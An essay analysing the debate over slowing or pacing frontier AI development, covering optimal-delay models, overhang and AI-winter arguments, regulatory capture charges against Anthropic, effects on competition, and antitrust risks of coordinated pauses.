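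The table shows how long a society should tolerate a risk that stays the same each year, but supporters of pacing expect safety work to reduce the risk. Tom Houlden added that possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. His original table of optimal pauses contained a coding error, and after he corrected it in August 2025, some of the optimal pauses were longer than zero.

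*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is much more favourable to taking risks. It considers only people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence only extended the average from 40 years to 60, *x* would have to be below about 33%.

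The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, but pacing is a choice about how long to wait. When Bostrom assumes that waiting can make AI safer, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains people little.

Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant risk of death and an average of 40 remaining years of life, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. That is about three times the real rate, because most people now alive will not die for decades. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile in the model only if it lowers that risk by about 2 percentage points. With the real death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough.

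In a more detailed version of the model, safety improves fastest just after AI reaches full human-level ability, when researchers can study the real system. Bostrom then often recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before wide deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. In the model, it also works better to decide on the basis of safety tests, launching sooner when a system passes and later when it fails. This supports capability thresholds over a fixed waiting period, as long as the tests are informative and officials act on them.

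Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. His reading fits the 97% figure better than it fits the later models. But even those models count only people now alive, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work.

### Would AI leap forward after a slowdown?

A slowdown could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability if companies kept buying chips and inventing better methods, then used them all at once when the limit ended. This is the overhang objection, and McAleese mentions a hardware overhang as one way delay could increase the danger from AI. If the industry's computing power doubled every year, companies would have four times as much after a two-year halt. Their first new models could be a much larger step than usual, and researchers would have had no intermediate versions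 to learn from.

The objection is weak against a single 90-day wait, which would add only about 19% to the chips in this example. It is stronger against the computing cap, because companies would keep earning money from customers and could spend it on chips. Suppose a company had cut capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 15%, and its total computing then doubled. If it returned to 64% when the cap ended, the computing for that research would immediately more than quadruple, to twice its level before the cap.

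A regulator could reduce the leap by lifting the limit gradually. Leicht thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but describes pacing as flattening the curve of progress. Extra chips cannot replace all the lost time, because researchers must learn from one experiment before designing the next. So a slowdown followed by some catching up could still leave the world with more time overall. But the regulator would have to keep some control after the emergency seemed to be over, which is what Thierer fears.

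By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would end the surge of investment on which recent progress depends. Investors would lose confidence, leading to an "AI winter" of scarce money and slow progress. This weakens the overhang objection, because companies without investors cannot stockpile many chips. Both an overhang and a winter could happen to some extent, but an overhang is more likely after a brief slowdown that leaves revenue intact, while a winter is more likely after a long halt that reduces revenue.

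In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of never restarting AI development is low. She compares this worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping AI too much. She is probably right that people would not forget a technology this useful. Nuclear power is still a warning, because Americans hardly built any reactors for decades even though they knew how. A pacing rule that lets companies keep selling and improving AI carries much less of this risk than a complete halt.

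### Could slower development speed up adoption?

Not everyone who wants the benefits of AI quickly opposes pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (22 September 2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao summarises his thesis as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about working carefully to avoid wasting time on mistakes. Applied to adoption, this means people would put AI to use sooner if its development were steadier.

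Suppose a hospital needs nine months to test an AI model, connect it to patients' records and train staff, while a much better model appears every three months. The hospital might keep postponing the project because any model it chose would soon be out of date. If better models came once a year, it would have more reason to start. Steadier progress could also prevent accidents that turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power.

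But a hospital can already choose one model and ignore the next three, and many organisations would rather have the better model sooner. Some may hold back because of cost, privacy or unreliable results, which slower frontier development would not necessarily fix. The argument fits Amodei's speed limit best, because hospitals could start using a new model during the waiting period.

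## Is the call for pacing regulatory capture?

Even if slowing AI does more good than harm, a badly written law could protect the largest AI companies more than it protects the public. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, calls Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Several writers who want far more regulation than Sacks does are also suspicious of Amodei's proposals.

### What counts as capture?

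The standard account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and end up with rules that mainly benefit them rather than the public. A government can fix prices or keep out new competitors, which companies cannot do alone. When Stigler wrote, for example, the federal board that controlled American air routes had not admitted a new major airline since 1938. The public tolerates such rules because each person loses little. If a rule costs 300 million customers $1 each and three companies share the money equally, each company gains $100 million and has a strong reason to lobby, while no customer has much reason to resist.

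Bruce Yandle, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that these rules often have sincere supporters too. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because it closed the legal shops. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. Yandle saw the same alliance behind American pollution rules. From the late 1970s, new coal power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted clean air, while eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to give utilities less reason to buy low-sulphur coal from the West.

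Neither theory says how to tell whether capture has happened in a particular case. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people diagnose it too readily, often just because a company benefits from a rule. Companies that make seat belts benefit from seat-belt laws, but those laws also save lives. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

1. A model of the public interest, clear enough for others to dispute.
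2. Evidence that policy has shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused it.

Carpenter also describes "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules it faces instead of using them against competitors. Anthropic's critics disagree about which kind of capture the company is attempting.

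### Who makes the charge?

Sacks accuses Anthropic of the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described. In August he said the company was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a repost of Fortune's AI newsletter. He compared a future regulator to the DMV, the notoriously slow state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The newsletter replied that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That shows regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model.

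Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants to hold AI companies responsible through product liability instead of an approval regime. Sacks thinks that if they are worried, they should slow down and stop asking for anything in return.

Much of Sacks's disagreement with Amodei is about how dangerous AI is. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) describes an interview in which Sacks suggested that fears of AI were overblown and "becoming a panic". If he is right, almost any burdensome rule would move policy away from the public interest, whoever proposed it. But the same rule might be well worth having if Amodei is right that AI agents could soon take over much of the internet.

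Karpf, who wants tougher regulation than Sacks, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He thinks that so much money predictably distorts even good intentions. He argues that the proposals in Amodei's September essay all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies shape their own supervision, even if their leaders mean well.

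Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills would either earn similar salaries, paid by people with a stake in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply to work there. Karpf compares this to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He says bank examiners can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks heavily.

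Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed but not wanting to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei's November outline answers part of this criticism. It would require companies to admit evaluators, and the government would license outside testers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. But a legal duty to admit evaluators does not determine who pays them or where they work next.

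### Anthropic's lead and its share offering

Anthropic's position when Amodei called for a slowdown in September is circumstantial evidence of regulatory capture. The company was ahead of OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf remarks that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps the order as it is.

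Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, since companies are more likely to agree to slow down if they lose nothing by it. But competitors trying to protect their profits would also want a limit that left everyone's position unchanged, which is one reason the companies' talks raise antitrust questions.

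He published the November outline less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz points out. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. According to a Reuters report cited by Parekh, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, although the essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run.

If investors had expected the proposed law to hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, its share price would probably have fallen. But this is weak evidence, because the shares were new and volatile, and investors may have thought the law would never pass, or liked the promise of better security. The timing of the outline doesn't prove much either, because Anthropic had supported regulation for years before it sold shares.

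### How do supporters answer?

Some signatories of the July letter have answered the charge personally. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that he signed simply because he agrees with the letter. He believes that every signatory he knows is sincere, and suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would disturb them to think the signatories mean it.

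I find this convincing about the signers' motives. More than a thousand employees at competing companies are unlikely to have coordinated a lie, and those who signed anonymously gained no public credit. But the letter asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and O'Callahan can vouch for his friends' reasons for signing, but not for what a company's lobbyists later ask Congress to do. A company with many sincere employees, Yandle's "Baptists", can still lobby for its own profit, as his "bootleggers" do.

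Amodei's main reply is that people should judge each proposal by its contents. He said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to suggest rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The framework Anthropic published in June fits that description fairly well. According to Quartz (2026), it covered only companies that trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up below both financial limits would have no new duties. This exemption weakens the claim that Anthropic wants to overload small companies with paperwork, though the rules would start to apply to a start-up just as it became a serious competitor.

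Several parts of the November outline would also hurt the leading companies. The speed limit would stop a company from using its best model for its most valuable purpose, and a government agency could block a training run on which a company had spent heavily. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, whereas an industry seeking regulation to protect itself would normally ask for compliance to shield it from liability. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

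People who fear AI more than Amodei does tend to find his plan too weak. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

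These estimates count against Sacks's version of the charge, since a rule that barely slows anyone would do little to hold back a company's competitors. They don't rule out corrosive capture. Some of the Democrats who will soon control Congress want much stricter laws, and a company that expects regulation anyway might prefer to help write a mild version.

### What have AI companies lobbied for?

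In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Interviews can show what informed people suspect, but they don't measure how often companies succeed.

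The companies' public record mostly fits those suspicions. In 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. Time magazine obtained the document and reported on it in 2023, when Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. The final Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, although it imposed separate duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Other technology companies had asked for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure.

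California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's current law, divided the industry in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and opponents argued that it would unfairly burden smaller developers. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after legislators made several changes the company wanted, but still complained that its whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

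If big AI companies generally saw strict rules as protection from small ones, OpenAI and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047. The laws later passed in California and New York are narrower. They cover only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on providers of computing power and on auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. The European Union's law, by contrast, lets regulators designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

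Companies now focus much of their effort on preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law. OpenAI published its own federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need to work. Anthropic, by contrast, had opposed a Republican plan to suspend state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that in June the company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

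### The leaked draft

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic appeared on 16 October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms, which look very different from what Amodei proposed six weeks later:

| Question | October draft | November outline |
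|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the company may pay | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
| Who can block a model? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined process |
| When can they block it? | When it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | When it poses an unacceptable risk to the public |
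| What happens to state laws? | The federal law overrides those on frontier safety | States can go further in most areas |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had better provisions on security and automated AI research, but it had no licensing for evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. A court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

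Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause and said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it would accept. Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

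Anthropic had a good, innocent reason to want a court involved after the abrupt takedown order in June, but that does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves. The draft looks to me like an attempt, whether or not Amodei intended it, to get weaker oversight than the company was asking for in public. That would be corrosive capture, nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

### The test, clause by clause

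Judging the November outline by Carpenter and Moss's test requires a model of the public interest. A reasonable one is that the law should reduce the risk of catastrophe while preserving as much as possible of AI's benefits and of competition. Sacks could accept this model and still oppose the outline, because he thinks the risk is small.

The outline does not meet the test's second requirement, because it has not changed any policy. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A proposal can be an attempt at capture, but only a law or a regulator's decisions can show that the attempt has worked. For now it is possible to ask only what each clause might do if Congress passed it, and what would later count as evidence of capture:

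| Clause | How it could serve the public | How it could serve Anthropic | Later evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | They reveal dangers before a model's release | It already writes them, so competitors bear more of the new cost | Companies win the right to define the risks |
| Testing and auditing | Outsiders can stop a dangerous model | Testers may know its methods best | Evaluators certify themselves, or newcomers wait much longer than leaders |
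| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can check a company's promises | It already admits them | Companies choose, pay and later hire most evaluators |
| Speed limit | People can study a model before it helps build the next | It may preserve the company's lead | The final definition rarely covers the leaders' models |
| Capability thresholds | Safeguards have to keep up with abilities | Its own safeguards could become the standard | The regulator accepts only one company's methods |
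| Federal floor, with liability | States and courts can make up for a weak federal law | Hardly at all | The final bill overrides state laws or shields companies from lawsuits |

The speed limit could hurt or protect the leading company, depending on what new models are compared with. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model in January and a competitor matches it in March. If a 90-day wait applies only to models significantly better than any that already exist, Anthropic has to wait until April, while the competitor can use its own model in March and overtake it. If the wait applies whenever a company greatly improves on its own earlier models, the competitor has to wait until June and Anthropic keeps its two-month lead. Amodei's phrase, "significantly greater capabilities", could mean either. Legislators could learn a lot from which version Anthropic's lobbyists prefer.

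Amodei has also supported three bills intended to slow China's AI development. They would protect American companies from foreign competitors, which is a classic benefit in Stigler's theory, but they also have a national security purpose that many people with no stake in Anthropic support.

Anthropic clearly meets part of the third requirement, since it has plainly tried to influence the law by publishing frameworks, circulating a bill and meeting legislators. Nobody has produced evidence that it did so to hold back its competitors. An internal memo showing that Anthropic chose a threshold based on which competitor it would catch would be strong evidence, as would a pattern of publicly supporting strict clauses while privately lobbying against them. The October draft is one example of the latter.

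In some ways, the White House Accord looks more like regulatory capture than Amodei's outline does. It is the main federal policy on the subject so far, and it is voluntary. If the public interest requires binding rules, the accord falls short in a way that suits the industry. But Trump had rejected a slowdown before the companies signed, so their lobbying may not have caused the result.

### Motive and effect

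Even proof of Anthropic's motives would not settle whether pacing is a good idea. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments agreed to the limits the next year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The environmentalists who supported scrubbers were sincere, but the rule they backed made clean air more expensive than it needed to be.

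A sincere call for pacing could do harm too. Congress might pass a weak law and believe it had dealt with the problem, which is what Hashim feared from the October draft. Motives still matter when outsiders cannot check a company's claims, because Congress has to rely partly on AI companies to tell it what their models can do. Motives also help predict what a company will ask for once the public stops paying attention. Karpf and Noah are therefore right to want other people to write the law, even if some of its clauses match Amodei's.

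Asking companies to support rules that hurt them is a good test of sincerity but a poor way to choose policy. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a far more costly law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so supporting that law would be convincing evidence of good faith. But the law could still be a mistake, because people who want to remove a model's safeguards would also have access to the weights.

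## Would pacing rules reduce competition?

A pacing law could weaken competition even if nobody intended it to. It could add costs that small companies struggle to pay, create an approval process that experienced applicants handle better, or keep the leading companies in their current order. If the companies instead agreed among themselves to slow down, the agreement could work like a cartel, in which competitors restrict what they sell so that they can charge more. How serious these dangers are depends mostly on which companies the rule covers.

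### The cost of compliance

Some of the cost of obeying a law is the same for every company. A developer needs lawyers, safety testers and secure records of what its chips are doing, and the cost of these does not rise in proportion to revenue. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million, which may be more than its whole profit. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the threshold California uses for the heaviest duties in SB 53, would spare the smaller company these costs.

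| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The threshold creates a problem for companies close to it. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but incurs $5 million in new costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, its revenue has to reach $524 million before it is as well off as it was at $499 million. Some companies might stay below the threshold on purpose, or sell themselves to a larger company that already pays the cost. Legislators could avoid most of this by phasing the duties in. If the cost rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in revenue to the full $5 million at $1 billion, a growing company would pay only one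 cent for each extra dollar of revenue in that range.

At the frontier, though, $5 million is a small expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so compliance would add at most about 1% to the costs of a company spending $500 million. The price of chips keeps out far more competitors than paperwork would. The objection is stronger if the law also requires expensive security against theft or makes a company wait.

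### Waiting for approval

A start-up may have nothing else to sell while a regulator reviews its new model. If it has $240 million in the bank and spends $20 million a month, it would spend half its money during a six-month review. An established company would keep earning from its older models in the meantime.

The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Sanders's proposal to India's "License Raj", the system of industrial permits that the country largely abolished in 1991. Big Indian companies hired lawyers and befriended officials, and the permit requirement became an advantage for them. But India required permits across much of its industry, and officials could refuse one because they thought the country already had enough factories. Amodei's regulator would deal with a handful of companies and could block a model only on safety grounds. The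 article also favours guardrails for the largest frontier models, as long as they target demonstrated risks.

Evidence from American medical devices is more mixed. The economist Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 34% longer (7.2 months) than companies that followed with similar devices. Critics of AI licensing predict the opposite, that approval will slow followers more than pioneers. But small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they could least afford a long and uncertain review. Waits were much shorter where the regulator had published clear guidelines. An AI regulator could help newcomers in the same way by publishing the safety cases it had accepted, with the dangerous details removed.

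### Would the leaders keep their lead?

Critics also fear that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the largest AI companies just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

Doctorow (2026) takes this further in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*. He believes the big AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. Customers can easily switch to a better model, so a company has to keep paying for improvements to keep the customers it has. A moratorium would let all of the companies stop paying for them. Anthropic's two profitable quarters suggest that the industry's finances are not as bad as Doctorow thinks, but a profitable company would also save money if it and its rivals could all stop improving their models.

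Whether the ranking would freeze depends on how the rule is written. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index of capability, a follower scores 80, and each gains 10 points a quarter. After a year, four different rules would give these results:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Both may gain only 5 points a quarter | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Only the leader is limited to 5 points | 120 | 120 | 0 |
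| Neither may go above 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

An equal limit is the worst of these rules for the follower, because the gap stays at 20 points but takes a year of progress to close instead of six months. The follower catches up when a rule applies only to the leader or sets a ceiling for everyone. Amodei's outline would partly do both, through its narrow coverage and its capability thresholds. The leader might still pass a threshold first if it had the best safety researchers.

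Letting followers catch up may make AI development more dangerous. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes Anthropic's warning about a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Legislators could reduce the danger by applying the pacing rule to each follower as soon as it reached the frontier. Followers could still compete to reach the frontier, but competition beyond it would be slower.

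A cap on computing for research could hurt smaller companies by driving down prices. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company ends up with more than two and a half times as much computing to sell to customers, so it would probably cut its prices. Customers would benefit, but smaller companies with weaker models would find it harder to compete.

Pacing rules can also hurt customers without reducing the number of competitors, because competition brings better models as well as lower prices. The Cato Institute's case against slowing AI focuses more on lost innovation than on which companies survive. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), published days after Amodei called for a slowdown, argues that people have found better ways to balance the risks while technology progresses "without shutting down innovation".

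In August, Huddleston's colleague Juan Londoño (2026) had given a more specific example in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Londoño argued that hackers can make up for a slightly weaker model by putting more people to work, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead, and a pause would let attackers catch up. This is a good reason to give defenders new models quickly, but it is a weaker argument against Amodei's speed limit, which would not delay sales to defenders.

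### What Europe's data protection law did

No country has tried a pacing law, so the best evidence about how one would affect competition comes from other regulations. Economists have closely studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, it has governed almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

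Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as placing advertisements and measuring traffic, before and after enforcement of the GDPR began. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so ten vendors with 10% each score 1,000. A 17% rise would bring that to 1,170, roughly the score for eight and a half equal vendors. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

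Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies. The first version of their study, from 2018, found that after the law took effect, Europe had 17.6% fewer deals relative to the United States, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The American comparison helps rule out worldwide changes in investment as the cause, but not other changes that affected only Europe. The study also covered just a few months under the law, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

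Rebecca Janssen and colleagues reported the largest effects in a 2022 study of mobile apps. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They used an economic model to estimate that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. However, the law affected the whole store at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that changed in 2018.

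These studies are good evidence that a law covering companies of every size can hurt small ones, at least for a while. The GDPR gives organisations with fewer than 250 employees some relief from record-keeping, but most of its duties apply to a one-person app developer as well as to Google. A pacing law with a $500 million threshold would exempt almost every company like the ones that left the Play Store, so the app study is mainly evidence against setting the threshold too low. The GDPR also did not slow improvements to Google's products, whereas a pacing law would slow the leaders directly.

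The vendor study is a closer match. Websites may have kept large vendors because those vendors seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise prefer one that federal examiners had inspected, even if the law exempted smaller suppliers. The investment study matters most for companies just below the threshold, because investors care about the rules a company will face once it has grown.

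### Regulating the largest developers

A threshold can be based on either the model or the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the company, and suggest that a frontier AI law should apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. In 2025 they counted five to ten US companies developing frontier systems. They point out that American law already regulates companies in this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

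Their main criticism of measuring models is that the computing used in training is a poor guide to danger. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more developers. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. Six years later the same run would cost $12.5 million, and fairly small companies would fall under a law written for the leaders. To prevent this, California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded a computing threshold and also cost at least $100 million to train.

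A computing threshold can also miss models that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. It is also unclear what to count when a developer uses a lot of computing to generate training data or restarts a failed run halfway through. If the law left such questions open, the companies with the best lawyers would probably get the most favourable interpretations.

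A rule that applies only to large companies would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A small company might build one cheaply by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. A large company might also avoid the rule by dividing its research among several smaller companies, so the law would have to count companies under common control together.

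Spending seems a better basis for a pacing law than revenue. A revenue threshold alone would have missed Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars without selling a product, but a spending threshold could have covered it. For smaller developers below the threshold, the government could test suspicious models at its own expense, so that testing did not add to their fixed costs.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

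Companies might prefer to avoid a law by agreeing on a slower pace among themselves, but that agreement could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering the justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

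Regulators have punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it reported the cartel. That agreement kept the air dirtier, whereas a slowdown in AI is meant to protect the public, but AI companies would need a court to accept that difference.

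Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. An American engineering society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

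The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who also pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of the plan:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement, but nobody can count on the others to pause.
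- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still restricts what another can sell.
- **The companies sign a formal pausing agreement.** This is the most dangerous, since a court might treat it as an open restriction on output.

To trust its rivals to pause, a company needs promises, notifications, inspections and penalties, which are also the best evidence a prosecutor could find of an illegal agreement. A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would largely solve this problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. This is a strong argument for government involvement even if the companies want to slow down. However, Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

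### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman is probably right about much of this work, because companies that compare methods for testing models are not restricting what they sell. A waiver would matter more for an agreement on how fast to improve the models.

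Sacks has refused to offer companies anything in return for slowing down. A company can legally slow down on its own, but his refusal doesn't help a company that will slow down only if its rivals do. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also rejects the request, though from a different position, and calls it "a ruse". It proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership.

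On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will need more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs must present facts that suggest a real agreement. Competitors may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself.

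The subscribers' case looks fairly weak on the public facts. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but admitting evaluators does not restrict output, and OpenAI's pauses in training followed its own security failures. Private messages between the companies could change that. The damages could also be large enough to worry the companies. If 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for six months, they would have lost $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million.

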